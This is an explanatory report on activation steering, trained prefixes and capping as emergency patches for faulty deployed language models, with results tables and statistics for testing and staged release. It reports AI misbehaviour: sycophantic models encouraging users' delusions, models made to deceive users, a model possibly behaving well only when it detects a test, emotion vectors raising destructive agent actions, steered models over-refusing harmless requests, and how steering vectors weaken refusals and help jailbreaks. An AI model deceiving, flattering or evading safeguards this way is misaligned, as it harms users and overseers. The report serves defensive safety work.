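To fix flattery, the provider would want a patch that changes what the model says without making it refuse to answer. A patient who writes about giving up tablets needs a warning, and would be no better informed if the assistant declined to discuss the subject.

Ghosh and colleagues designed SafeSteer for this purpose. They compute a separate vector for each category of harm by subtracting average activations, as described above, and add it at one layer so that the model answers more safely. In one of their examples, a user asks for insults for someone who is pale, and the steered model suggests asking whether the person is all right.

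The results depended heavily on the model. The table shows the share of answers that GPT-4 judged unsafe, using prompts from BeaverTails, a public collection of harmful and harmless conversations.

| Category | Llama-2-7B, before and after | Llama-3-8B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Child abuse | 80.3% → 58% | 80.1% → 0.7% |
| Terrorism and organised crime | 82.7% → 48% | 85.3% → 3.3% |
| Hate speech | 56.7% → 32% | 61.3% → 2.9% |

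The same recipe nearly eliminated unsafe answers in one model and left more than half of them in the other. On Llama-3-8B, coherence scores for these three categories fell by a seventh to a fifth, so some of the safer answers were also worse written. A provider would need to test the method on its own model before an incident to know which result it would get.

Herbster and colleagues looked for a way to keep the text coherent by comparing plain addition with two methods that score each token and correct only those on the wrong side of a boundary. The first method shifts such a token's score to a fixed target, usually near the average for good answers. The second reflects the token across the boundary, so tokens farther from the boundary move more. In the worked example, the boundary could lie halfway between the two averages, at 2.12. The token (4, 2, 0) scores 2.83, so the first method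 would move it to (2.5, 2, −1.5) and the second to (3, 2, −1). Neither would change (1, 5, 0).

The researchers instructed Llama-3.3-70B to deceive or dismiss its users, then tried to restore honesty or compassion by steering. All three methods restored most of the missing behaviour and differed mainly in how much they harmed the model's other behaviour. Plain addition lowered scores on three tests of general ability and made the model repeat itself more as conversations went on. The reflecting method did the least harm. The targeting method did nearly as well, except that on Llama the honesty boundary was so close to ordinary text that the method corrected many tokens unrelated to lying.

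Herbster and colleagues took the honesty vector from the original model and applied it to a copy that had become generally less honest after being fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The copy's score on MASK, a test of honesty, rose from 46.2% to 79.4% with the targeting method and to 74.6% with the reflecting method. If this holds more widely, a provider could compute vectors for honesty, sycophancy and similar traits from a version it trusts, store them, and use them when a later version goes wrong. The provider would then not need to collect examples during the incident, though it would still have to check that the old vector worked. Herbster and colleagues had not yet tried sycophancy, which they list as future work.

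### Capping along the assistant axis

Some faults appear only after a conversation has drifted far from ordinary requests. ChatGPT encouraged Allan Brooks's delusions over nearly a month, and it would be hard to pick out one sentence that a patch should have prevented. Lu and colleagues, who include researchers from Anthropic, tried to keep the model's overall manner stable.

Researchers had three open-weight models answer 240 questions while playing each of 275 characters, such as a consultant, a ghost or a pirate, and again while behaving normally. Subtracting the average activations for the characters from those for normal behaviour gave a direction called the assistant axis. A high score on this axis means the model is behaving as a helpful assistant, as it normally does. The score stayed high in conversations about coding and editing, but fell when simulated users revealed emotional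 distress or pressed the model about its own consciousness.

The axis points towards the behaviour that the researchers want to keep, so the patch stops the score from falling too low. It uses the capping formula from earlier, with *min* in place of *max* to set a floor instead of a ceiling. They set the floor at the 25th percentile of scores in 912,000 recorded answers, most of them in character. This is roughly the average score of the model's normal answers, so the patch probably makes small changes to many ordinary tokens. Applying the patch at one layer had little effect. They needed to apply it at eight neighbouring layers out of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and 16 out of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

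Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on 1,100 jailbreak prompts that asked the model to play a harmful character, and it did not lower scores on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose the layers and the floor by their results on these same tests, so the effect on new prompts could be somewhat smaller.

The researchers then replayed longer conversations with the patch switched on. In one, a user who was coming to believe in a secret theory of machine consciousness said their relatives were worried. The unpatched Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." With capping, it responded more cautiously and nudged the user towards healthier behaviour. In another, the unpatched Llama endorsed a user's wish to leave the world behind, whereas the capped version treated the messages as signs of serious distress.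 These replays are too few to tell how often capping would help real users, but they cover harm that develops slowly, which classifiers handle worst.

Lu and colleagues set their floor using English. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) repeated the procedure for Qwen3-32B in 31 languages. They found that in all 30 of the other languages, the model's average activations during normal behaviour were already below the English floor. The patch would therefore change ordinary answers in those languages, and the changes would be largest in the languages with the least text online.

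The direction carried over to other languages better than the floor did. Its similarity to the English direction ranged from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish, where 1 means identical. Yoo and colleagues also tested steering in nine languages against a jailbreak that normally obtained harmful help 51% of the time. Steering the model strongly towards the assistant end of the axis cut this to 23%, and the English direction worked about as well as each language's own. A provider in a hurry could therefore probably reuse one direction everywhere, but it would need to set a separate floor for each language or restrict the patch to the languages it had checked.

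### Training a prefix

A company can also train a patch instead of computing one from averages. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) put 50 "virtual tokens" in front of the user's text. Each virtual token is a list of numbers in the format the model uses internally for words, but it need not correspond to any actual word. Training adjusts only these tokens and leaves the model's weights fixed. The patch is somewhere between a prompt edit and a steering vector, because it enters where a prompt does but can hold instructions that nobody could write in words.

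For Llama-2-7B, the prefix has about 200,000 numbers, or 0.003% of the size of the model. In the first stage of training, engineers train the prefix to make the faulty model imitate the answers of a safer reference model. In the second, they take pairs of answers to the same prompt, one from each model, and train the prefix to make the safer answer more likely and the other less likely. They use only pairs in which one answer is clearly safer than the other and is also acceptable in itself.

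Arif and colleagues compared how well the prefix and LoRA reduced toxic language in Llama-2-7B. LoRA, which Peng and colleagues used to update their classifier, adds a small set of trained weights to a model.

| Method | Numbers trained | Training time | Extra time to run the model | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, larger version | 40 million | 2.32 hours | 24% | 73% |
| LoRA, smallest version | 2.5 million | 2.00 hours | 22.5% | 69% |
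| Prefix | 0.2 million | 1.70 hours | 2.5% | 69% |

The prefix is nearly as effective as the larger LoRA and takes much less compute to run, but it is only slightly quicker to train. A steering vector takes minutes to compute once the examples exist, so the prefix is more useful on the second or third day than in the first few hours. Training would presumably also take longer on a much larger model.

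The harder requirement is an existing reference model without the fault. It can come from another developer, and the engineers only need its answers. If an update caused the incident, the previous version would often work. The provider could train a prefix that makes the new version behave like the old one only on the subject where the new one fails. This would keep the update's improvements, which a rollback would lose. If every available model flatters its users, this method can't fix flattery because there is no reference model to copy.

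Prefixes also combine badly. Arif and colleagues trained one prefix against toxic language and another against gender bias. The first alone cut the toxic rate on a difficult set of prompts from 100% to 43%, but when they averaged the two prefixes, the rate returned to 100%. When they trained a single prefix on both problems in turn, mixing in examples of the first, the rate was 58%. A provider that finds a second fault a week after the first would have to train again, and might lose part of the first repair.

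### Steering compared with prompting

A steering vector takes longer to build than a sentence in the system prompt, so it is worth building only if it does something the sentence cannot. The evidence that it does is mixed. According to Herbster and colleagues, simple prompts outperformed steering on AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, and another group found that steering produced honesty only weakly and that fine-tuning did better.

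Herbster and colleagues attribute much of this to poor training examples and badly chosen layers. On the MASK test they cut the rate of dishonest answers by 60%, compared with 15% in the earlier work. But a comparison between two steering methods is little evidence about how steering compares with prompting. Their experiment also gives a reason to try a prompt first. They measured steering by how closely it restored the behaviour of a model with an honest system prompt, so a developer who controlled the prompt could have got that behaviour by using the honest one.

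Two other comparisons favour patches. Lee and colleagues instructed models in a prompt to answer questions on one subject and refuse all others, and CAST enforced this restriction better for most subjects. Arif and colleagues found that adding "Generate safe responses" reduced toxic language only marginally, far less than their prefix did. But a one-line instruction is a weak baseline. A team handling a real incident would write several versions, include examples and test them, and neither comparison shows that a patch would beat the best of those.

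Prompting is therefore the sensible first step when the company controls the product's system prompt, but steering looks more useful when someone else does. A provider with thousands of API customers cannot rewrite all their prompts, and some of those prompts may be causing the harm. Herbster and colleagues' results suggest that a vector can keep a model fairly honest even when its system prompt tells it to lie. A vector also takes up no space in the context window, and users cannot read it or ask the model to ignore it.

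### How many hours each step takes

Few publications report how long it takes to build a whole activation patch. Lee and colleagues say that others could repeat most of their experiments within an hour, most of it spent searching for a layer and threshold, but they worked mainly with small models and already had their data. The estimates below assume a well-prepared provider. They are rough, but they agree with the two hours allowed for building in the earlier 24-hour example.

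| Step | Time | What must exist beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Gather contrasting examples | 30 to 60 minutes | Stored conversations that staff may use, and a model that can write variants |
| Record activations and compute the vector | 5 to 15 minutes | Access to the weights, and software that records activations |
| Choose the layer, strength and limit | 30 to 60 minutes | A stored test set, a reliable automated grader and spare AI chips |
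| Check the effect on new examples | 15 to 30 minutes | Examples of the fault that nobody has used in the earlier steps |

The third step is feasible on the first day only if the team has already prepared an automated grader it trusts. If the engineers try every combination of ten layers and four strengths on 200 test messages, the model produces 8,000 answers, or 2.4 million tokens at 300 tokens per answer. A server that generates 2,500 tokens a second would finish in 16 minutes, but people would need hundreds of hours to read all the answers.

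A provider could also save time by working out in advance, for each model it releases, which layers respond best to patching for several common kinds of fault. It would then need to search only two or three layers during an incident instead of all of them.

Serving software may be the biggest obstacle. Herbster and colleagues applied their vectors through hooks, small pieces of code that intercept a layer's output. They used vLLM, a program for running models quickly, only for the model that graded the answers. Hooks are fine for an experiment, but a public service processes many users' requests together on each chip, using code that engineers have tuned for speed. A patch has to work within that code without slowing it down. If a gate applies to only some of the conversations being processed together, the software must keep those separate from the rest. A provider that has never built this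 would need days or weeks to do so, but one that already has it could load a new vector much like a new setting.

### What laboratories have done in public

The best-known public example of a steered model is "Golden Gate Claude", a demonstration that Anthropic briefly opened to anyone in May 2024. Researchers had turned up an internal feature of Claude 3 Sonnet that represented the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model kept bringing up the bridge in answers to unrelated questions. The demonstration showed that a company could serve a steered model to the public, but it was hardly evidence that steering can repair a model safely, because the steering disrupted ordinary answers on purpose.

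Laboratories have since used steering to examine their own models before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company gave only to selected partners, describes suppressing the model's internal signs that it is being tested. This is a way to check whether the model behaves well only because it has detected the test. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of that part of the card, the steered model was more likely to help with misuse and follow harmful system prompts. Steering had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. Even with steering, the model misbehaved less often than the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without it.

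Anthropic also steered the model with vectors for emotions, which it obtained by contrasting activations on stories about characters who felt those emotions. *White-Box Interpretability*, another summary of the card, reports that vectors for positive emotions made destructive actions more common and vectors for negative emotions made them rarer. Steering a gloomy assistant towards cheerfulness could therefore make it more reckless when it uses tools.

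In both cases Anthropic used steering to study a model, not to correct one already serving customers. Lee, Ghosh, Herbster, Arif, Lu and their colleagues likewise tested their patches in experiments on open-weight models. In January 2026, Lu and colleagues described making such interventions fit for live products as an open challenge. Probes are further along, since Google DeepMind already runs them in products that use Gemini. Its servers can therefore read activations at full speed, which is part of what a patch needs. Software that also changes activations has to meet a higher standard, because its mistakes directly affect the answer.

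## Testing a patch for new harm

An activation patch can fix one fault and cause others, because the directions inside a model overlap. A vector that makes an assistant less flattering might also make it refuse harmless questions, get sums wrong or give in to jailbreaks more easily. These new faults may not show up in the conversations that led to the patch. OpenAI missed GPT-4o's flattery before release because no test measured it, and a team that checks a patch only against the original fault takes the same kind of risk.

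### Lost capability and false refusals

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues tried to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refuse more harmful requests. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's activations into thousands of features. They looked for features that were active when the model refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail, then held one of them at a high value during every answer. For comparison, they tried a system prompt that told the model to consider safety before responding.

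| Measure | No change | System prompt | Feature held at 10 | Feature held at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Harmless prompts refused | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Attacks over several turns that succeeded | 55.9% | 29.4% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

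MMLU offers four answers to each question, so at the higher setting the model did only moderately better than guessing. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in the benchmark answers, but the steered model chose option C far more often than any other. Amplifying a feature for philosophy could do even more damage, which suggests that the problem was the steering method rather than the refusal feature. Llama 3.1 8B followed the same pattern at a gentler setting. Steering raised its refusal rate from 59.8% to 80.0% on harmful prompts, but also from 3.1% to 11.9% on harmless ones, and lowered its MMLU score by about nine points.

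Many of the harmless prompts in these tests deliberately resembled harmful ones, so ordinary users would meet fewer refusals than the table shows. Compared with steering, the system prompt blocked fewer single harmful prompts, but it stopped more of the attacks over several turns and caused almost no loss of capability. A team testing a patch should therefore run the best available prompt edit through the same tests for comparison.

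Other methods do much less damage. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, University of Maryland) tested five kinds of steering on four models with up to 8 billion weights. Only one combination of method and model caused a statistically significant loss of capability, although that loss was severe (the model's MMLU score fell from 62% to 33%). *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that steering disturbed reasoning less than any other ability.

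A patch's side effects depend on its strength as well as its method. *Steering Without Side Effects* (Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2024) found that steering vectors strong enough to improve safety could lower a model's score by about one point on MT-Bench, which rates conversation quality out of ten. The paper compares this drop to halving the computing power used for the model's initial training.

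### Weaker resistance to jailbreaks

Goyal and Daumé wanted to stop models from refusing harmless questions, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They built their vectors from 256 training examples of each kind of prompt, including refusals of harmful requests in order to preserve those refusals. Then they tested the steered models on 100 harmful requests, first as plain questions and then combined with 25 jailbreak texts. The table gives results for the simplest method, the difference between average activations. Scores show the percentage of answers that a classifier judged safe.

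| Model | Safety on plain requests, before and after | Safety on disguised requests, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 97% → 93% | 55% → 27% |
| Qwen 7B | 88% → 86% | 60% → 44% |
| Llama 3B | 95% → 87% | 92% → 77% |
| Gemma 2B | 92% → 96% | 60% → 44% |

Most of these patches would have passed a test that used only plain requests. On Llama 8B, the share of wrongly refused questions that the model would now answer rose by 8 percentage points, but its safety score on disguised requests fell by 28. The researchers suggest that safety fell because a jailbreak makes the activations for a harmful request more like those for a harmless one, so a vector that makes the model more likely to answer harmless requests also makes it more likely to answer disguised harmful ones.

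A vector can weaken refusals even when it has no connection to safety. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) tested one that made models format their answers as JSON, a layout that other software can read. Llama-2-7B's share of valid JSON rose from 61% to 74%, but the share of plainly worded harmful requests it fulfilled also rose, from zero to 11.5%. A second vector, which made models more willing to answer ordinary questions, had a larger side effect. On Llama-3-8B, it cut refusals of harmless prompts from 2% to zero but raised compliance with harmful ones from 2% to 38.5%.

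Both vectors also helped an automated attack that keeps rewriting a request until the model complies. Its success rate against Llama-2-7B rose from 77% to 89% with the JSON vector and to 95% with the other vector. Two more attacks also succeeded more often against the steered model, but the researchers tested them on only 50 requests. The success rate of one rose from 10% to 20%, or from five successes to ten, which could easily be chance.

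Adding even a random vector to a model's activations can weaken its safeguards. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this to several models that had refused all 100 harmful requests in a standard test. Harmful compliance rose from 0% to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and the request. Llama 3.1 8B complied 4.6% of the time on average, while its MMLU score fell by less than 1%, so a capability test would not have revealed the problem. However, the random vector was large, three-quarters as long as the model's average activations, and a carefully tuned patch may need a much smaller one.

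Korznikov and colleagues also steered a model with 1,000 features from a sparse autoencoder, most of them for innocent ideas, and 817 made it comply with at least one harmful request. A feature representing "brand identity" did so through a commercial steering service at its default settings. But the most damaging feature worked on only 35 of the 100 requests, and success on one type of request was a poor predictor of success on another. Small safety tests are therefore unreliable. If a patch makes a model comply with 5 out of 100 harmful requests, a team that tests 10 of the 100 at random has about a 58% chance of finding none of the 5.

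### Overlap with the direction that governs refusal

Refusal seems to depend heavily on one direction in a model's activations. Researchers compute it like other steering vectors, by comparing activations on two sets of prompts, in this case harmful and harmless ones. A patch that pushes against this direction will probably make the model refuse less, even if the patch was meant to fix something else.

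In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on six models with 3 to 32 billion weights. They steered each model towards traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness, and measured how often harmful requests succeeded, with and without two simple jailbreaks. Depending on the trait, the success rate rose by up to 57 percentage points or fell by up to 50. A trait's name was a poor guide to its effect. For example, steering a model towards cooperating with other AI systems made it harder to jailbreak.

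A vector's similarity to the refusal direction predicted its effect better. The researchers measured this as cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite directions. In every model except the smallest, it accounted for at least 85% of the variation in how much the vectors changed the success of one of the jailbreaks.

The sycophancy vector pointed away from refusal and made models easier to jailbreak. An anti-flattery patch for the insurer's assistant pushes towards refusal, so its most likely side effect is more false refusals, such as declining to discuss a patient's tablets. Li and colleagues found that another vector that pointed towards refusal sharply increased refusals of harmless prompts.

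An obvious remedy is to remove the overlap before using the vector. If *v* is the steering vector and *r* is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, the corrected vector is *v − (v · r)r*. In the three-number example from the previous section, a patch pointing from flattering answers to sound ones is (−2, 0, −2). If the refusal direction is (−0.6, 0.8, 0), then *v · r* is 1.2 and the cosine similarity is about 0.42. Subtracting 1.2 times *r* leaves (−1.28, −0.96, −2), which no longer points towards or away from refusal.

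The correction helps less than the strong correlation would suggest. Across the six models, Li and colleagues found that it reduced the average change in attack success by only 11% to 25%. For Qwen 14B under one jailbreak, the average change fell from 20.6 to 17.4 percentage points. They suggest that refusal may depend on several directions, of which *r* is only one, or that later layers may recreate the part that the engineers removed.

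One of the methods Goyal and Daumé tested makes a similar correction, and it also helped only partly. It reduced the fall in safety on disguised requests from 28 points to 25 on Llama 8B, and from 16 to 12 on Qwen 7B. (The method also applies its vector differently, so the correction may not deserve all the credit.)

Korznikov and colleagues have more direct evidence that overlap isn't the whole explanation. The 30 features that most weakened Llama's safeguards had an average similarity of 0.027 to the refusal direction. They think steering in the early and middle layers disrupts the computation that produces a refusal, rather than cancelling a refusal that already exists. Both accounts could be right. Vectors for social traits such as sycophancy may well contain a component of refusal, and almost any steering that is strong enough may disturb the model in other ways.

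Xiong and colleagues trace the damage to the first few tokens of an answer, where their vectors changed the model's word probabilities most. These tokens usually determine whether the model refuses ("Sorry, I can't") or complies ("Sure, here is"), and once an answer has begun helpfully, the model tends to continue that way. In a preliminary experiment, they built a vector from harmful as well as harmless prompts, and it weakened safety less while remaining useful. An emergency team could copy this with little extra work by including refusals of harmful requests among its examples of good behaviour. However, Goyal and Daumé included such refusals, and their models still became easier to jailbreak.

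A team can calculate a patch's similarity to the refusal direction in seconds. The result is best used to decide where to look for harm, because a patch with low similarity can still be unsafe.

### Changes in other safety traits

Siu and colleagues looked for side effects of steering, using 17 sets of questions on subjects such as bias, made-up facts, flattery, political opinions and moral judgement. They steered three models with five methods, each time trying to change one behaviour and measuring all the others.

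Social behaviour changed most, deteriorating by 76% in the worst case. This category included flattering users, claiming to have human feelings, favouring particular brands and trying to prolong a conversation. Making a model more willing to answer harmful requests also consistently made it more sycophantic, which fits the geometry Li and colleagues found.

Other effects were harder to predict. Vectors meant to stop models contradicting the information they were given moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. Reducing one form of bias in Qwen sometimes worsened another. A provider can't rely on results from a different model, or even from a different method on the same model.

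Siu and colleagues summarise a vector's side effects by squaring the change in each score the vector was not meant to affect, averaging the squares and taking the square root. This stops rises and falls from cancelling out, but it can hide a large change in one score. If 1 of 16 scores moves by 20 points and the others stay the same, the result is only 5. For a patch, the individual scores matter more than the summary, because an insurer might tolerate a small shift in political opinions but not a 20-point rise in invented facts.

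### Different effects in agents

Engineers usually choose a vector's strength by testing it on single questions and answers, but many products run the model as an agent, with long instructions, a list of tools and the results of earlier steps in its context. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, tested whether the same strength has the same effect in both settings. He steered six open models at a range of strengths to refuse more or to refuse less, and estimated the strength needed for half the full effect. The agents used simulated tools. Strengths can be compared only within a row, because each model has its own scale.

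| Model and effect | Chat | Agent | Agent as a share of chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, more refusals | 4.8 | 5.9 | 121% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, more refusals | 17.8 | 17.5 | 99% |
| OLMo 2 7B, fewer refusals | 17.9 | 12.4 | 69% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, more refusals | 33.0 | 20.6 | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B, more refusals | 2,320 | 1,434 | 62% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, fewer refusals | 17.0 | 6.2 | 36% |

In most of these cases the agent needed less steering, so a patch tuned in chat would be too strong. Llama needed more, but that result is less certain because it loses statistical significance under a stricter rule for which strengths to include. Pinto is an independent researcher and tested only a few models, but his advice to test several strengths in the setting where the patch will run is easy to follow.

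Steering a model too strongly can make its outputs incoherent, as happened in one result that he excluded from his conclusions. When he steered OLMo to refuse more, the vector seemed almost fully effective in the agent at a strength of 30, but only 23% of the agent's outputs were coherent. At 43, 1% were coherent and the measured effect had disappeared. Someone who tested only for the target behaviour might have approved a strength of 30.

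Steering can also change which actions an agent takes. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) describes five vectors for traits such as autonomy, persistence and deference in an agent. All five influenced a shared tendency to act independently. The persistence vector, for example, affected autonomy more than persistence. With the autonomy vector, the share of the agent's tool calls that ran code rose from zero to 48%. With a tool-use vector, 88% of the calls were web searches.

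Tests of tool choice can also easily be too narrow. Earlier researchers had shown that a vector can switch an agent from one tool to another, but *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026) reports that methods designed for a choice between two options break down when an agent has many tools. The insurer's assistant might stop cancelling prescriptions and start changing their doses instead. The provider should test it with every tool the real product has, and check both that it has stopped cancelling prescriptions and what it does instead.

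### Gating and training for tolerance

Most of these experiments steered every conversation. A gate, which applies a patch to only some conversations, limits how many users a side effect can reach. Suppose a patch spoils 5% of the harmless conversations it touches. On a service with 10 million conversations an hour, it would spoil about 500,000 an hour without a gate, and about 5,000 if a gate applied it to only 1% of conversations.

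Siu and colleagues compared gated and ungated versions of the same vectors. For vectors meant to change how models handled harmful requests, gating reduced side effects without making the vectors less effective. Gating worked badly for bias, probably because the test questions resembled the everyday instructions the researchers had used to set the gate, so it opened too often. Gating can't help when the side effect occurs in the conversations the patch is for. One gated vector, meant to stop Llama contradicting its source material, left the model partly jailbroken and much more biased.

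If a patch's gate opens for 1% of harmless conversations, a random sample of 2,000 will contain only about 20 that the patch affects. The team should therefore run the tests a second time with the gate forced open. The second run shows how the model behaves when the gate opens by mistake, or when an attacker works out which subjects open it.

Stickland and colleagues tried to make the model itself more tolerant of steering. Before any incident, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on ordinary questions while adding steering vectors of random strength to its activations. Training penalised the difference between the steered model's word probabilities and those of the original, unsteered model. They added no vector in some of the training, so that the model would also keep working normally without one.

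Steering still worked after this training, although the training could have taught the model to ignore every vector. This was apparently because the training questions were ordinary ones, which look very different from jailbreaks. With a vector for harmlessness switched on, the best version prevented 44% of the jailbreaks that had worked on the original model, and its MT-Bench score fell by only 1.5%. With a vector against sycophancy, the same trained model agreed less often with wrong answers that users suggested. A provider might therefore be able to train a model once and later steer it against faults that the provider has not yet seen.

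The method changes the model's weights, so a provider has to apply it before release and then repeat the safety tests. More than half of the jailbreaks still worked, and Stickland and colleagues say they were not aiming for near-perfect reliability. They also tried a probe as a gate and had to place it fairly late in the model, because probes in earlier layers were poor at recognising harmless prompts. Tolerance complements a gate well, because a tolerant model should give nearly the same answer as before when the gate opens by mistake.

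### From small models to frontier models

Most of these results come from open models with 2 to 8 billion weights, because researchers need access to the weights and small models are cheap to run. Several of these models were released in 2023 or 2024. The largest commercial models have had far more safety training, and their providers also run classifiers that would stop some of the harmful answers counted here. A model that reasons at length before it answers may also have more chance to recover from a compliant opening. The percentages in this section are therefore poor predictions for a frontier model.

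However, there is little sign that the problem disappears as models grow. Li and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen with two jailbreaks. Steering changed the success rate of one jailbreak by an average of 3 percentage points in the smallest model and 18 in the largest, which has 32 billion weights. For the other, the change peaked at 21 points in the 14-billion-weight model and fell to 13 in the largest. Korznikov and colleagues also broke the safeguards of a Llama model with 70 billion weights, using vectors chosen for that purpose. Siu and colleagues found that the same traits were vulnerable in three sizes of Qwen, though the largest had only 7 billion weights.

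The best evidence of steering's side effects in a frontier model comes from Anthropic's work on Claude Mythos Preview, where steering with vectors for positive emotions made destructive actions more common. A provider should expect the same kinds of side effect in a frontier model and measure their size itself. It could do much of this measurement before an incident by steering each new model with a few vectors it may later need.

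### A test that fits into hours

Xiong and colleagues recommend treating a steering vector as a behavioural "patch", even when it comes from harmless data, and repeating safety tests whenever the vector, its strength or the layers it is applied to change. The earlier 24-hour example allowed three hours for testing. To use those hours well, a provider needs most of its test prompts, its graders and its limits for acceptable results ready before the incident. If engineers set the limits after seeing the results, they will be tempted to choose limits that the patch meets.

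A team can first run the model on some ordinary prompts, with and without the patch, and compare the probabilities it gives to the first word of its answer. This check needs no grading and takes minutes, so the team can use it to discard the worst settings before running longer tests. Siu and colleagues used a check of this kind to reject vectors that disturbed ordinary answers. When they left it out, side effects often more than doubled.

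The main test compares the patched and unpatched models on six sets of prompts. One set contains the prompts from the incident itself. For the insurer's assistant, these are the messages from patients whom it praised for deciding to stop a medicine. Another set contains close variants that were not used to build the vector. They describe other medicines, use other languages or bring up the subject late in a long conversation.

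Harmless look-alikes are messages that sound similar but deserve a warm or straightforward answer. Examples are a patient who has stopped a medicine on a doctor's advice, one who has given up smoking, and one who wants to know what a tablet is for. This set finds false refusals and needless warnings, which would annoy patients even if the assistant answered the question. The jailbreak set should contain both plain and disguised requests, because the Maryland results looked reassuring on plain requests alone. It should also cover many kinds of harm, since a vector may weaken the model's defences against fraud but not those against violence.

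The capability questions can come from public benchmarks with known answers. The agent tasks should use copies of the product's tools that aren't connected to live systems. In some of these tasks, cancelling a prescription should be the correct action. A few questions about bias, invented facts and political opinions would cover the traits that Siu and colleagues found most unpredictable.

| Set | Trials per version | What that number can detect |
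|---|---|---|
| Incident's own prompts | 300 | Whether the fault has become much rarer |
| Close variants | 300 | With no failures, a failure rate below about 1% |
| Harmless look-alikes | 2,300 | A rise in false refusals from 1% to 2% |
| Plain and disguised harmful requests | 430 | A rise in successful attacks from 5% to 10% |
| Capability questions | 1,100 | A fall in correct answers from 80% to 75% |
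| Agent tasks | 200 | A rise in wrong actions from 10% to 20% |

The first five sets require 4,430 answers per version. At 300 tokens each, the two versions produce about 2.7 million tokens, which takes 18 minutes on a server generating 2,500 tokens a second. An agent task might take 10,000 tokens, so running 200 tasks on both versions takes another 27 minutes. That leaves two hours for grading, for people to read a sample of the answers, and for a second attempt at a different strength. The team should hold some prompts back for the second attempt, because a setting chosen to pass one set of prompts may do worse on others.

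### How many trials are enough

The table uses two calculations. The first applies when no trials fail. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is *(1 − p)ⁿ*. With 300 trials, this chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so a team that sees no failures can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. The second calculation gives a range for the true rate when some trials fail. If the patch fails 12 times in 300, the true rate probably lies between 2% and 7%.

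The second calculation covers a comparison between two versions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from *p₁* to *p₂*, using the usual 5% threshold for significance, each version needs about this many trials:

*n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²*

The 7.84 comes from the chosen threshold and the 80%. For a rise from 1% to 2%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0295 ÷ 0.0001, or about 2,300 requests. Detecting a large regression takes far fewer. A few dozen requests would usually have exposed the jump from 2% to 38.5% that Xiong and colleagues found in Llama-3-8B.

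Both calculations assume independent trials, and a hurried team can break this assumption. Suppose it writes 30 prompts and samples 10 answers to each. If answers to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together, with a correlation of 0.5, the 300 answers carry as much information as about 55 independent ones. A clean result then only shows that the failure rate is below about 5%. Writing more prompts is better than sampling more answers to the same ones, and a language model can write new prompts quickly.

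Testing both versions on the same prompts requires fewer prompts than testing each on a separate set, because the team can ignore those that both versions handle equally well. Suppose the patch fixes failures on 0.5% of prompts and causes new ones on 1.5%, raising the overall failure rate from 1% to 2%. A paired comparison needs about 1,570 prompts to detect this increase, compared with 2,300 per version for separate sets.

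Mistakes by the automated grader increase the number of trials needed. If it wrongly marks 2% of good answers as failures, a real rise from 1% to 2% looks like one from about 3% to 4%, and detecting it takes roughly 5,500 trials per version. Running many tests also makes false alarms more likely. A harmless patch measured on 17 separate scores has about a 58% chance of seeming to change at least one of them significantly. Engineers should repeat a surprising result on new prompts before abandoning a patch over it.

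A test of this size cannot detect very rare harm. In the 24-hour example, a patch that spoiled three conversations in every 100,000 would have lost its benefit over a prompt edit. Ruling out that rate takes about 100,000 answers with no failures. Ten servers could generate that many in 20 minutes, but a grader that wrongly flags even one answer in 1,000 would report about 100 false failures, and someone would have to read them all.

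## Releasing the patch and replacing it with a lasting fix

Tests cover only situations engineers thought of, so a company should release a patch in stages. It also needs a plan for removing the patch, because an emergency fix that nobody reviews can stay in service indefinitely.

### A staged release in two hours

The earlier 24-hour example allowed two hours for releasing the activation patch. By then the prompt edit had cut harmful conversations from 1,000 to 400 an hour, out of 10 million, and the patch should cut them to 100. If 1% of conversations normally contain a refusal, the company could use this schedule:

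| Share of users | Time at this step | Conversations with the patch | What the team can measure | Withdraw the patch if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 minutes | 50,000 | Refusals, errors, speed and length of answers | More than 567 contain a refusal |
| 10% | 30 minutes | 500,000 | Harmful conversations | Staff confirm more than 10 |
| 50% | 30 minutes | 2.5 million | Rarer side effects and load on the servers | Complaints or delays pass a limit set beforehand |
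| 100% | The last 30 minutes, then until the patch expires | 10 million an hour | Effects that build up over days | Any of these rates passes its limit |

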